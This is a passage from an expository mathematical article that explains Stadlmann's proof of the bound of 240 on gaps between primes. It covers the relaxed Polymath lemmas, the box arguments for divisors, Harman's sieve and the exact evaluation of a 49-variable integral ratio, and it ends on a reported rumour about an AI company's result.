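The same comparison explains the constants in the conditions. If ω and δ are negligible, r has log-size γ and q has log-size 1/2 − γ. In Lemma 3 the final modulus then has log-size 4(1/2 − γ) + γ = 2 − 3γ. Half of this must be less than γ, so the condition is 2 < 5γ. In Lemma 5 the factor in n is regular, so there are no unknown values of β to remove and step 5 is unnecessary. The modulus stays at 2(1/2 − γ) + γ = 1 − γ, and the condition is 1 < 3γ. Lemma 4 comes close to the same modulus for irregular factors, but it requires the second divisor u so that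 q can be split into u · v and only the short factor v doubled.

### How Stadlmann relaxed the old proofs

Polymath assume dense divisibility throughout, but their proofs use it only at a few points. The first four steps take up about nine pages and require just one factorisation, d = q · r with r slightly smaller than n. Stadlmann restated their result as Lemma 8, which leaves the allowed values of q and r arbitrary. For each of Lemmas 3 to 6, she then specified the values that the rest of the proof needs.

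Lemma 3 required the least work, because the original proof uses no other factorisation and already relies on the simpler exponential sum bound. Polymath had applied the argument only to factors of almost equal length. They noted in a remark that it also works for less equal lengths, under a condition equivalent to Stadlmann's, but it could not reach 0.4, so it was of no use to them. Stadlmann needs Lemma 3 only for factors close to x^(1/2), since Lemmas 4 and 6 cover the smaller ones.

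In Lemma 4, Stadlmann replaced the q-van der Corput bound with a simpler one. The old bound would have required another divisor of the modulus, which a large prime factor could make impossible to find. Her lemma covers a shorter range of γ as a result. At ω = 0.003 and δ = 0.028, it works only for γ above 0.423, while Polymath's version works above 0.404.

The moduli q_1 and q_2 may also have a common factor q_0, which complicates the proof. In the original argument, the required size of u depends on q_0, so one would have to know in advance which two moduli the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality would pair. Stadlmann instead used a fixed interval for u and checked that the final bounds still hold.

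Common factors are rare because Polymath moves all the primes up to exp((log x)^(1/3)) from q into r, which leaves q_0 either equal to 1 or larger than this cutoff. For most moduli, these small primes have a product below any fixed power of x, so moving them hardly changes the size of r. The remaining moduli are so few that a crude bound is enough. Stadlmann keeps this step unchanged.

Lemma 6 covers the remaining range between 0.4 and 0.423. It requires three divisors because the 2025 proof splits r once more and applies a separate q-van der Corput argument, which Stadlmann kept. The original theorem assumed smooth moduli, but its proof uses only these three divisors.

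The proof of Lemma 7 instead applies completion to the three regular factors first, which leads to sums in several variables that require Deligne's theorems rather than Weil's. Polymath's argument then splits the modulus at a point that varies from case to case, while Stadlmann chose a single splitting point near x^(1/3) so that one divisor is enough. Polymath's condition is equivalent to 28ω + 9γ + 2δ < 4, and Stadlmann's choice replaces 2δ with 8δ. At the published values, the upper limit for γ drops from 0.429 to 0.410, which is still above 0.4.

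### Checking the estimates

Stadlmann lists her changes to the original proofs by page and equation number rather than repeating all 50-odd pages, and she recommends reading the changes alongside the originals. Anyone who wants to check Lemmas 3 to 7 therefore also needs Polymath's paper, Baker and Irving's paper, and her own 2025 paper.

Some of this checking is quick. In Lemma 5, the estimate holds if 3(1/2 + 2ω) − (3/2)(γ − δ) < 1, and doubling both sides and rearranging gives the condition 12ω + 3δ + 1 < 3γ from the table. Confirming that the list of changes is complete takes much longer. A step that used dense divisibility or smoothness without this being stated would not appear in the new paper, so a checker has to read the old proofs in full with the weaker assumption in mind.

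Lemma 6 probably needs the most care. Changing the permitted sizes of u and d_1 introduces extra powers of q_0, which Stadlmann tracks through more than twenty pages of the 2025 paper to the three inequalities at its end. The margin for d_1 is 52ε in the statement of the lemma but 100ε when the proof repeats it. This mismatch is harmless because ε can be arbitrarily small.

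## Do the chosen parameters meet every condition?

The new estimates apply to a modulus only if it has divisors of particular sizes. The caps in Stadlmann's region limit only the number and total size of a modulus's large factors, so she had to prove that the caps guarantee those divisors, which she does in Proposition 3. She also had to show that the three types of convolution are enough to recover the primes, which she does in Proposition 2. A reader can check both requirements by hand for the published region.

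Both propositions involve three numbers that mark where each type of estimate takes over:

- ξ_1 is the smallest log-size of the regular factor in Type I.
- ξ_2 is the smallest log-size of either irregular factor in Type II, so these factors range from ξ_2 to 1 − ξ_2.
- ξ_3 is the largest log-size of the three regular factors in Type III.

For the bound of 240, Stadlmann takes ξ_1 = 0.38 and ξ_2 = ξ_3 = 0.4.

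### Sorting large factors into boxes

Stadlmann shows that a modulus has a divisor with log-size between a and b, where b − a is at least δ, by sorting the modulus's large factors into two boxes. One box holds a total log-size of at most b, and the other at most 1/2 − a. By her Lemma 11, if the large factors fit into the boxes, every modulus of log-size at least 1/2 has the required divisor.

The proof is the construction described earlier: multiply the factors in the first box together, then add small primes until the log-size reaches a.

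The lemma also has to work slightly below 1/2, because the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem covers moduli up to x^(1/2 − η) for every fixed η > 0 but not up to x^(1/2). Stadlmann's sieve weights stay a small fixed distance inside the caps, which leaves unused space in the second box, so the lemma still works if η is smaller than that space.

Some estimates need two divisors, r and u, that share no part of the modulus. If r must have log-size between a_1 and b_1, and u between a_2 and b_2, there are three boxes with capacities b_1, b_2 and 1/2 − b_1 − a_2. Small primes go into the second box until u is large enough, and the remaining ones are used for r. This leaves at least b_1 − b_2 + a_2 for r, which is enough if the interval for r is at least as long as the interval for u.

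Stadlmann's own estimate (Lemma 6) also needs a divisor d_1 of r, and the permitted size of d_1 depends on r. She therefore uses a fourth box and divides the large factors of r between d_1 and the rest of r. After completing u and r, she builds d_1 from its own box and the small primes already in r.

For example, suppose the modulus has log-size 0.505 and the shorter factor of the Type II convolution has log-size γ = 0.4. Suppose also that each of the two lists of divisors behind the modulus has large factors of log-size 0.05, 0.06 and 0.06, which add up to the cap of 0.17, and that the smooth part consists of eleven primes of log-size about 0.015. One of the 0.05 factors goes in the box for u, and the other five large factors go in the box for d_1.

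| Divisor | Permitted log-size | From large factors | Small primes | Resulting log-size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.067 to 0.095 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.08 |
| r | 0.372 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 6 | 0.38 |
| d_1, a divisor of r | 0.312 to 0.34 | 0.29 | 2 of the 6 in r | 0.32 |

The three remaining small primes belong to neither u nor r.

### Where the inequalities come from

In Proposition 3, Conditions I to III ensure that the interval for each divisor has length at least δ, so that multiplying by a small prime cannot skip over it. Conditions A to E give the sizes of the boxes.

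The Type I estimate shows how both kinds arise. It holds for moduli up to x^(1/2 + 2ω) if 12ω + 3δ + 1 < 3γ, where γ is the log-size of the regular factor. Here δ is the length of the interval for r, which can exceed the threshold for a large factor. Stadlmann uses nearly the longest interval the estimate allows, which has length γ − 4ω − 1/3. Since the upper end is γ, the lower end is 1/3 + 4ω for every γ. The second box therefore has room for 1/2 − (1/3 + 4ω) = 1/6 − 4ω, and the first has room for at least ξ_1. These are the limits in condition A. The interval is shortest when γ = ξ_1, so condition I requires ξ_1 − 4ω − 1/3 to exceed the large-factor threshold δ.

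The same calculation for the other estimates gives the remaining conditions. In D, Stadlmann goes back to the shortest permitted interval, because the room in the first box is γ − 2δ − 8ω_0, which shrinks as the interval gets longer. The modulus has size x^(1/2 + 2ω_0), while ω describes the largest modulus.

### Harman's sieve and the cost of a minorant

Stadlmann splits the primes into convolutions with Harman's sieve, which starts from *Buchstab's identity*. Let ψ(n, z) be 1 if n has no prime factor below z, and 0 otherwise. For u < z,

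ψ(n, z) = ψ(n, u) − Σ (over primes p dividing n with u ≤ p < z) ψ(n/p, p).

The sum removes the numbers whose smallest prime factor lies between u and z. For example, if n = 385 = 5 · 7 · 11, u = 3 and z = 20, then ψ(385, 3) = 1. The only non-zero term in the sum is for p = 5, since 385/5 = 77 has no prime factor below 5. The right side is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, which matches the left side.

A number n between √x and x is prime exactly when ψ(n, √x) = 1. Applying the identity repeatedly expresses the primes through sums over products of a few primes, some with a plus sign and some with a minus sign. Stadlmann (2024) points out in *Topics in sieve theory* that this has an advantage over Heath-Brown's identity because the functions being convolved are never negative. If no estimate covers a piece with a plus sign, deleting that piece leaves a minorant.

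The problematic pieces here count products of five primes of nearly equal size. When ξ_2 is above 0.4, some of these products have no group of factors in the Type II range, as in the earlier example of five factors of log-size 0.2. Proposition 2 subtracts two sums over such products from the indicator of the primes. The resulting minorant ρ has two drawbacks.

The first constant, c_1, is the share of the primes' total that is lost, so the sum of ρ(n) over n from x to 2x is about (1 − c_1) · x/log x. It is a sum of two integrals over the log-sizes of the five primes. The log-sizes add up to 1, which leaves four free variables, each with a range proportional to ξ_2 − 0.4. So for ξ_2 close to 0.4, c_1 shrinks like the fourth power of ξ_2 − 0.4. It can be tiny in practice. *Visiting early at prime times* (2024) lists Baker and Irving's minorant with a parameter of 1 − 8 · 10⁻⁶. If that parameter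 is the minorant's density, its c_1 is below one part in 100,000.

The second constant, c_2, measures how far ρ can fall below zero. The first subtracted sum counts a product of five primes at most 4 times and the second at most 20 times, so ρ(n) is never below −24. Stadlmann takes c_2 = 24 whenever ξ_2 exceeds 0.4.

This matters because of the epsilon enlargement, which drops B², the square of the part of the sieve sum beyond the inner limit, from the count of primes. That is safe for the primes themselves, but with a minorant B² · ρ(n) can be negative, and the best available lower bound is −c_2 · B². The criterion for two primes becomes

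k · ((1 − c_1) · J − c_2 · K)/I > 1,

where K is the part of the integral I that comes from points whose other k − 1 coordinates add up to more than the inner limit. For k = 49 and c_2 = 24, the factor in front of K is 1,176. If a thousandth of I came from such points, the loss would be about 1.18, more than the 1 that the whole ratio has to exceed. A minorant is therefore compatible with the enlargement only if F is almost zero beyond the inner limit.

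The formula for J also restricts the region, because it relies on n + h_i having no contributing divisor except 1. This can fail for a minorant, which can be non-zero at products of five primes. Stadlmann's minorant avoids the problem if all those primes are too large for the region. They all exceed x^(1 − 2ξ_2), which is less than x^0.2 when ξ_2 is above 0.4. The published cap of 0.15 on a single large coordinate would leave room for such a minorant, but a region containing the whole Bombieri–Vinogradov simplex would not, because one coordinate can reach 0.25 there.

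The proof of 240 avoids all these losses by taking ξ_2 = 0.4. Every prime in the two subtracted sums would then need a log-size above 1 − 2 · 0.4 = 0.2, and two of them together would need a log-size below 0.4, which is impossible. Both sums are therefore empty, and ρ is the indicator of the primes. Then c_1 = c_2 = 0, and the criterion reduces to kJ/I > 1. Charton and colleagues also use the primes themselves in their proof of 212.

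### Checking Proposition 2

Proposition 2 has five conditions on ξ_1, ξ_2 and ξ_3.

| Condition | Value for 240 |
|---|---|
| 2ξ_1 + 3ξ_2 < 2 | 1.96 |
| ξ_1 + 9ξ_2 < 4 | 3.98 |
| 2ξ_1 + ξ_2 > 1 | 1.16 |
| 17ξ_2 < 7 | 6.8 |
| ξ_2 ≤ ξ_3 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

The first four conditions come from the steps of Harman's sieve. For instance, the first ensures that a leftover factor is too small to be a product of two primes, so it must be prime. The last condition ensures that Type III starts to apply where Type II stops.

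### Checking the lengths of the intervals

The region has A_1 = 0.253, so ω = A_1 − 1/4 = 0.003. Each interval must be at least δ = 0.028 long. The table leaves out margins of about 10⁻¹⁰, which are much smaller than the differences shown.

| Condition | Formula | Length | Excess over 0.028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, regular factor up to x^(1/2) | ξ_1 − 4A_1 + 2/3 | 0.0347 | 0.0067 |
| I, regular factor just above x^(1/2) | 9/7 − 34A_1/7 | 0.0569 | 0.0289 |
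| II, first expression | ξ_2/10 − 32A_1/10 + 8/10 | 0.0304 | 0.0024 |
| II, second expression | ξ_2/4 + 11/16 − 3A_1 | 0.0285 | 0.0005 |
| III | 11/8 − 7A_1/2 − 9ξ_3/8 | 0.0395 | 0.0115 |

Condition II also requires 19/2 − 36A_1 − 13δ to be at least 0. Its value is 9.5 − 9.108 − 0.364 = 0.028, which equals δ by coincidence. This requirement ensures that Lemma 6 still works at γ = 0.4227, where Lemma 4 takes over. It allows a length of about 0.0327 there.

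### Checking the boxes

The caps limit the large factors of a modulus to a log-size of 0.17 from each list of divisors, or 0.34 in total. In conditions A, B, C and E, the first box alone is big enough.

| Condition | Used for | Room in the first box | Room in the other boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Type I | 0.380 | 0.155 |
| B | Type II, γ from 0.4536 to 0.5 | 0.4536 | 0.061 |
| C | Type II, γ from 0.4227 to 0.4536 | 0.4227 | 0.040 and 0.034 |
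| E | Type III | 0.382 | 0.1575 |

The last number for C differs from Stadlmann's printed formula, which gives 0.047. The room in the third box increases with γ, and the formula uses the room at the largest γ. But a single way of sorting the factors can only work for every γ if it fits the room at the smallest γ, which is δ + 2ω = 0.034. This slip doesn't matter here because the third box stays empty, but it could matter for a region with higher caps.

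The proof of Proposition 3 also uses a condition missing from the list A to E, for Type I convolutions whose regular factor is slightly longer than x^(1/2). Its first box has capacity 0.494, so the large factors fit easily. For the same range, Charton and colleagues add to the Type I estimate the hypothesis that the irregular factor has the Siegel–Walfisz property, because the proof swaps the two factors and applies a Type II estimate. With ξ_2 = 0.4, using Heath-Brown's identity instead of Harman's sieve avoids this range, because Polymath's classification then requires the Type I estimate only for regular factors longer than about x^0.6, which are longer than any modulus.

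### The four-box condition

Condition D takes more work because it has to hold for every γ from 0.4 to 0.4227 and every ω_0 from about 0 to 0.003. The four boxes have room for

γ − 2δ − 8ω_0, 1/2 − γ − 2ω_0, 4ω_0 + δ and 8ω_0,

apart from margins of 10⁻¹⁰ in the first three. The first is smallest at γ = 0.4 and ω_0 = 0.003, where it is 0.4 − 0.056 − 0.024 = 0.32. The second is smallest at γ = 0.4227 and ω_0 = 0.003, where it is 0.0713. The fourth never exceeds 0.024, too little for even one large factor. The first two boxes are enough, as two cases show.

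1. If both lists have at most two large factors, each list adds up to at most 0.15. The total is at most 0.30, and everything fits in the first box.
2. If some list has three or more large factors, they add up to at most 0.17, so the smallest is at most 0.17/3, or about 0.057. It fits in the second box. Its log-size is at least 0.028, so the others add up to at most 0.34 − 0.028 = 0.312 and fit in the first box.

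Stadlmann divides the cases slightly differently. If either list has at most two large factors, the total is at most 0.15 + 0.17 = 0.32, and she puts everything in the first box. But with the margins included, the room in that box can be as low as 0.32 − 2 · 10⁻¹⁰, so a total of 0.32 can be too large by 2 · 10⁻¹⁰. The two cases above avoid this problem without changing the caps, because a total above 0.30 requires a list with at least three large factors.

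The fourth limit is written as 8ω_0, but Lemma 13, the four-box lemma, gives 8ω_0 plus a small positive margin. This margin matters for moduli just below x^(1/2), where ω_0 is negative. Without it, the limit would also be negative, and even an empty box would break it. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem covers all moduli up to x^(1/2 − η), and a small enough η keeps the limit with the margin positive for the rest. Charton and colleagues treat moduli around x^(1/2) explicitly in their own proof, by factorising the moduli at x^(1/2) and showing that the same factorisation still works slightly below it.

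### How much room is left

With A_1 and δ fixed, and with the primes themselves instead of a minorant, the conditions leave these ranges:

| Parameter | Lowest possible value | Chosen value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ_1 | 0.3733 | 0.38 | 0.4 |
| ξ_2 | 0.398 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ξ_3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4102 |

The upper limit for ξ_1 comes from Proposition 2, and ξ_1 has to stay strictly below it. The tightest condition on A_1 and δ is the second expression in II, which comes from Stadlmann's own Type II estimate. At ξ_2 = 0.4 it becomes

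δ ≤ 0.0375 − 3ω,

apart from the tiny margin. Raising ω by 0.001 therefore lowers the largest possible δ by 0.003. At ω = 0.003 the limit is 0.0285, so the published 0.028 uses nearly all of it. If δ stays at 0.028, A_1 can rise only from 0.253 to about 0.25317.

The caps have more room, since the two-case argument for D would still work if they rose from 0.15 to 0.159 and from 0.17 to 0.173. The largest total would then be 0.346, which still fits in the first box of A, B, C and E. In case 2, removing the smallest of the three factors would leave at most 0.318.

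To find still higher caps, Stadlmann suggests a computer search over lists of log-sizes, each a multiple of a small step c. For a list with m entries, the computer tries every way of sorting the entries into the boxes while leaving m · c of room for rounding. A smaller step gives caps closer to the best possible but makes the search take longer. She expects near-optimal caps to be easy to find when there are few large factors. For the bound of 240, she didn't use the search and chose caps that can be checked by hand.

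## How was a ratio of integrals in 49 variables computed?

After choosing the region, Stadlmann had to find a symmetric function F on it for which kJ/I exceeds 1 with k = 49. Nobody knows a formula for the best F in so many variables. Like Maynard and Polymath, she chose a finite list of functions and looked for the best combination of them. Finding that combination is a standard linear algebra problem. Calculating the integrals that go into it was harder, because the caps make the region much more complicated than a simplex.

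### The search as an eigenvalue problem

Let the chosen functions, the *basis*, be G_1, …, G_l, and let F = c_1·G_1 + … + c_l·G_l. Squaring F and integrating turns I into a sum of terms c_i · c_j · ∫ G_i G_j. The integrals of the products G_i G_j form a matrix M_1. Expanding kJ in the same way gives a second matrix M_2, so that

kJ/I = (cᵀ M_2 c)/(cᵀ M_1 c),

where c is the column of coefficients.

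At the maximum of this quotient, a small change in c has no first-order effect. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

M_2 c = λ M_1 c,

where λ is the value of the quotient. The numbers λ for which this equation has a non-zero solution are the *eigenvalues* of the problem, and the solutions c are the *eigenvectors*. The largest eigenvalue is the best ratio this basis can give, and its eigenvector contains the coefficients of the best F.

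With two variables, one can do the whole calculation by hand, for example on the simplex t_1 + t_2 ≤ 1 with the basis G_1 = 1, G_2 = 1 − t_1 − t_2.

| Product | Entry of M_1 | Entry of M_2 |
|---|---|---|
| G_1 with G_1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| G_1 with G_2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| G_2 with G_2 | 1/12 | 1/10 |

The 1/4, for instance, comes from integrating both functions over t_2 from 0 to 1 − t_1, which gives 1 − t_1 and (1 − t_1)²/2. The integral of their product over t_1 is 1/8, and multiplying by k = 2 gives 1/4.

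The equation for c has a non-zero solution only if the determinant of M_2 − λM_1 is zero:

(2/3 − λ/2)(1/10 − λ/12) − (1/4 − λ/6)² = 0.

This simplifies to 10λ² − 16λ + 3 = 0, whose solutions are about 0.217 and 1.383. The larger solution is the best ratio, compared with 4/3 for the constant function. Its eigenvector gives F = 1 + 1.277 · (1 − t_1 − t_2), up to a constant factor.

### The polynomial basis

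Adding higher powers of 1 − t_1 − t_2 would hardly improve this, because a function that depends only on t_1 + t_2 cannot give a ratio above 8/j², or about 1.3833, where j ≈ 2.405 is the first zero of the Bessel function J_0. But adding t_1² + t_2² as a third basis function raises the best ratio to about 1.3857, close to the 1.38593 that Polymath found with larger bases. The new function can take different values at points with the same t_1 + t_2, such as 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5) and 0.82 at (0.9, 0.1).

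For longer tuples the basis consists of similar products. Let P_j be the power sum t_1^j + … + t_k^j, and let u be the outer limit of the region minus the total P_1. Charton and colleagues used all products of a power of u with power sums of even index, up to a chosen degree. Up to degree 4 there are ten such functions:

1, u, u², u³, u⁴, P_2, u·P_2, u²·P_2, P_2², P_4.

Leaving out the odd power sums shortens the list. Stadlmann defines her basis slightly differently, as products of powers of 1 − t_1 − … − t_k with squares of symmetric polynomials. Taken literally, this definition gives an infinite family, so she probably means symmetric polynomials in the squares t_1², …, t_k², which would give the same kind of list.

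She also gives two different values for the highest degree, 21 in her introduction and 19 in the section on the integrals. The discrepancy changes the amount of computation but doesn't affect the logic, because the larger basis contains the smaller one and any F with a ratio above 1 is enough. The table below counts the functions of the even-power-sum type up to each degree, and the matrix entries left to compute after using the matrix's symmetry.

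| Highest degree | Where it occurs | Functions | Different entries per matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Stadlmann's section on integrals | 568 | 161,596 |
| 21 | Stadlmann's introduction; Charton and colleagues | 846 | 358,281 |
| 25 | an earlier calculation for 246 | 1,780 | 1,585,090 |
| 27 | Polymath's best value for 246 | 2,526 | 3,191,601 |

In the short article *Prime Gaps and Numerical Eigenvalues*, the numerical analyst Nick Trefethen recounts asking Maynard over lunch what calculation the number 246 came from. Maynard replied that the bound follows if a certain 1,780 × 1,780 matrix has an eigenvalue above 4. That size matches degree 25, which was already enough for 246.

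Stadlmann takes the lower degree of her basis as a sign that the new region is a large improvement. This is reasonable, since she reached a shorter tuple with at most about a third as many functions. But it doesn't show how large her margin was.

Polynomials are not the only possible basis. Lewulis (2026), in *Clusters of primes revisited*, used functions of the form

F = Q(1 + ε − P_1) / ((1 + a·t_1) ⋯ (1 + a·t_k)),

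where Q is a polynomial in one variable and a is a positive number. Each factor 1/(1 + a·t_i) falls quickly at first and then slowly, much like the shape that the proof of the upper limit for M_k suggests. With a = k log k and Q of degree at most 4, there are only five coefficients to choose. For the plain simplex, the results compare with Polymath's as follows.

| k | Five coefficients, Lewulis | Polymath |
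|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.38518 | 1.38593 |
| 10 | 2.54252 | 2.54547 |
| 50 | 3.93707 | 3.93586 |
| 100 | 4.57584 | 4.46424 |

The integrals are also easier because the denominator is a product, which lets a Laplace transform turn the integral over k variables into an integral over one variable that contains a k-th power. Lewulis worked with the plain and the enlarged simplex, where the only restriction is on the sum of the coordinates. Stadlmann's caps also restrict the sum of the large coordinates, so these formulas do not apply to her region without changes.

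A better basis does not seem to be enough for k = 49 without a new region. *NeuralCert* (2026) describes a computer search for good functions at k = 49 that used the epsilon enlargement and only the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem. The search did not reach the required ratio of 4. Such a search gives only lower bounds on the best possible ratio, so a better function may still exist.

### Why the integrals had to be exact

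Small errors in the matrices can produce a false result. In the example with two variables, rounding the entry 1/12 to 0.08 gives a largest eigenvalue of 1.391, which is above the proven upper limit of 1.3863 for k = 2.

Large bases are more sensitive to errors in the entries because many of their functions are nearly proportional to each other. To measure how close two functions G and H are to proportional, one can divide ∫GH by the square root of ∫G² · ∫H², which gives 1 if they are exactly proportional. For (1 − P_1)^18 and (1 − P_1)^19 on the simplex of size 1 in 49 variables, the result is 0.992. The eigenvalue calculation has to separate such functions, which magnifies the errors. Polymath's ratio for k = 50 exceeded the threshold by only about 0.1 percent, so a small error could matter.

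On a plain simplex there is a formula for the exact values. For whole numbers e_1, …, e_k and b,

∫ t_1^(e_1) ⋯ t_k^(e_k) · (1 − t_1 − … − t_k)^b = e_1! ⋯ e_k! · b! / (k + e_1 + … + e_k + b)!,

where the integral runs over the simplex of size 1. With k = 2 and every e_i equal to 0, the values b = 0, 1, 2 give the entries 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of M_1.

No single formula of this kind covers Stadlmann's region. The first step in computing J is to integrate over one coordinate t while the other 48 stay fixed, and the largest permitted t depends on those 48 in several ways. Because of the limit on the total, t can be at most 0.2605 minus their sum. If t is above δ = 0.028, it also counts as a large coordinate and has to fit under the cap.

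| Large coordinates among the other 48 | Sum of all 48 | Limit from the total | Room under the cap | Largest t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.15 | 0.1105 | 0.15 | 0.1105 |
| one of 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.1105 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| two of 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.0805 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| three of 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.0605 | 0.02 | 0.028 |

In the last row, the cap leaves no room for another large coordinate, but t can still be a small one, up to 0.028. The program has to integrate a different polynomial for each limit.

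Polymath had suggested using densely divisible moduli to enlarge the support, but noted that the resulting integrals would be hard to evaluate for k around 50, according to OpenAI's *Improved Short Gaps Between Primes*, which proves the bound of 186. Stadlmann found that Mathematica, a standard program for symbolic calculation, could take ten minutes or more to integrate a polynomial in only ten variables. The time seemed to grow exponentially with the number of variables, so 49 variables were impractical.

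### Separating small and large coordinates

Stadlmann's own program starts by treating the coordinates below δ separately from those above it. For the triangle t_1 + t_2 ≤ 1 and any δ up to 1/2, this divides the area as follows.

| Number of large coordinates | Area | Area for δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | δ² | 0.01 |
| 1 | 2δ − 3δ² | 0.17 |
| 2 | (1 − 2δ)²/2 | 0.32 |
| Total | 1/2 | 0.50 |

This makes the caps easier to handle, since they apply only to the large coordinates. For example, if two large coordinates can add up to at most 0.6, only the third row changes. Its area becomes (0.6 − 2δ)²/2, or 0.08 for δ = 0.1.

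There are 2^49 ways to choose which of the 49 coordinates are large, more than 500 trillion. But the basis functions are symmetric, so only the number of large coordinates matters. A point in Stadlmann's region has from zero to six large coordinates, so seven cases are enough for each entry of M_1.

The basis also limits the work within each case. With even power sums and degree at most 21, a product of two basis functions expands into terms in which at most 20 of the 49 variables appear with their own exponents, and the rest appear only through the total.

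### Recursion and matrix products

The next step uses the fact that each integral over small coordinates is a polynomial in δ, although the polynomial changes at certain values of δ. A simple example is the area of the part of the square [0, δ]² where t_1 + t_2 ≤ 1. If δ is at most 1/2, the condition excludes nothing and the area is δ². If δ is between 1/2 and 1, the condition cuts off a right triangle with legs of length 2δ − 1, so the area is δ² − (2δ − 1)²/2.

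| Range of δ | Area | Coefficients of 1, δ and δ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | δ² | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1/2 to 1 | δ² − (2δ − 1)²/2 | −1/2, 2, −1 |

A computer can store the lists of coefficients instead of working with the integrals. In general, the list depends on the whole-number part of 1/δ. If the limit on the total is not 1, the list depends on the whole-number part of that limit divided by δ.

Stadlmann's program finds the lists recursively, using those for fewer variables to calculate the ones for more. In the example, fix t_2 = t. Then t_1 can run from 0 to δ or 1 − t, whichever is smaller. For δ above 1/2, this length is δ until t reaches 1 − δ, and 1 − t from there to t = δ. Integrating over t gives

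δ(1 − δ) + (2δ − 1)/2 = −1/2 + 2δ − δ²,

which agrees with the second row. The same kind of step leads from two variables to three, and eventually to 49.

The powers of 1 − t_1 − … − t_k in the basis need another device. If one expands such a power and integrates one variable at a time, the degree rises at every step and the number of different polynomials soon becomes unmanageable. Stadlmann replaces the power with an integral over an extra variable s, which runs from 0 to (1 − t_1 − … − t_k)^b. For a fixed s, the condition on the other variables becomes

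t_1 + … + t_k ≤ 1 − s^(1/b).

This is the original condition with a smaller limit. Rescaling the variables brings the limit back to 1 and replaces δ with δ/(1 − s^(1/b)). The program has already computed the integral without the extra power, so only the integral over s remains. For instance, with one variable and b = 1, t ranges over an interval of length δ when s ≤ 1 − δ and of length 1 − s when s is larger. Integrating these lengths over s gives δ(1 − δ) + δ²/2 = δ − δ²/2, the same as integrating 1 − t directly from 0 to δ.

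Finally, the program combines the small and large coordinates. Let U be the sum of the large coordinates and A the limit on the total. Integrating over the small coordinates gives a sum of terms, each a stored coefficient times a power of δ and a power of A − U. Integrating those powers over the large coordinates gives a second list of coefficients. The whole integral is the product of the list of stored coefficients, a matrix and the second list. Stadlmann assembles the more complicated integrals for her region from such products.

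Charton and colleagues integrated over a region of the same type by a different route. They subtracted the threshold from each large coordinate and used inclusion–exclusion for the upper limits, so that the simplex formula covers every piece. For the square [0, δ]² with δ at most 1/2, one starts with the whole triangle, subtracts the two parts where one coordinate exceeds δ, and adds back the part where both do:

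1/2 − 2 · (1 − δ)²/2 + (1 − 2δ)²/2 = δ².

They also proved that the integrals are rational numbers whenever the parameters of the region and the coefficients of F are rational. Stadlmann's parameters are all rational (δ = 7/250, for instance), so a computer can store every matrix entry as an exact fraction.

### From an approximate eigenvector to a proof

The eigenvector does not have to be exact. Stadlmann found it using decimal approximations of the matrices, replaced its coefficients with nearby rational numbers, and then evaluated the quotient exactly with the original matrices.

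In the example with two variables, one could replace the coefficient 1.277 with 5/4. The quotient is then

(2/3 + 5/8 + 5/32) / (1/2 + 5/12 + 25/192) = 278/201,

or about 1.383085, compared with 1.383095 for the true eigenvector. Changing the coefficient by 2 percent lowers the ratio by only about 0.00001, because first-order changes have no effect at the maximum.

If rounding makes the eigenvector worse, the quotient falls, and the search may fail to find a proof that exists. But rounding cannot produce a false proof, because the quotient is the exact ratio kJ/I for a specific function F. Trefethen describes the same approach in the calculation for 246, where the participants computed an approximate answer and then verified it rigorously. He says this is often much more effective than interval arithmetic, which keeps upper and lower bounds at every step, because those bounds can grow far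 apart during a long calculation.

For k = 49, Stadlmann found a vector for which the quotient exceeds 1. The computation took days and a large amount of memory.

### The code and data

The first version of Stadlmann's paper states that the quotient is greater than 1 but gives neither its value nor the vector. She explains the program's main ideas and promises to upload the full code once she has added comments to make it readable.

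A reader checking this step from that version alone has to write a new program, recompute the matrices and search for a vector. The paper gives all the parameters of the region, and any vector with a quotient above 1 would prove the result, so the new vector does not have to match hers. On 7 September 2026, MathWorld listed no verification of her matrix computation in a proof assistant. Hanxin Zhang used exact arithmetic programs to check the finite calculations in a separate preprint, also for the bound of 240.

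The numerical evidence for some of the other bounds is easier to examine. *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*, by Chen, Hariharan and colleagues, describes a computer-checked proof of the 246 bound that assumes only the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, so the proof has to include the numerical inequality. For 186, OpenAI published the coefficient tables, the interval algorithms and a program that verifies the numerical bounds. For 212, Charton and colleagues give their ratio to twenty decimal places, beginning 4.00438, and the threshold is 4.

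Their calculation also gives another way to complete the numerical part of the proof of 240. They proved that every admissible 45-tuple contains two primes infinitely often. Deleting four members from an admissible 49-tuple leaves an admissible 45-tuple, so the same is true of every admissible 49-tuple. This argument does not use Stadlmann's unpublished vector, but it still depends on her estimates for primes in arithmetic progressions.

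## Why did the paper stop at 240, and how was it received?

In her introduction, Stadlmann calls 240 the "smallest possible improvement" on 246 and presents it as a "proof of concept" because she had limited time and resources. She writes that the same method could give a better bound with greater resources.

Much of Stadlmann's paper is more general than a proof of 240 requires. The proof does not use the extra layers, the minorant or the computer search for caps. These would be of little use if she only wanted to go from 50 members to 49, so she had probably planned a stronger theorem.

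Stadlmann describes the limit on polynomial degree in more detail than her other computing limits, because Polymath's degree of 27 was impractical for her. But Charton and colleagues then reached 212 with the same highest degree as hers, 21, on a region of the same type. The choice of region therefore seems to have mattered more than the degree. Each new region needs new matrices, so a program that takes days for one region cannot test many. Kowal's Polish news report, *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026), cites mathematicians who think 212 is close to what Stadlmann could have reached with more time and computing power.

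### From the rumour to the announcements

On 22 August 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematical social network Mathstodon, reported a rumour that an AI company had lowered the bound on prime gaps "significantly". The company was allegedly holding the result back for "maximum marketing impact", perhaps until it released a new model. The post named neither the company nor the new bound.

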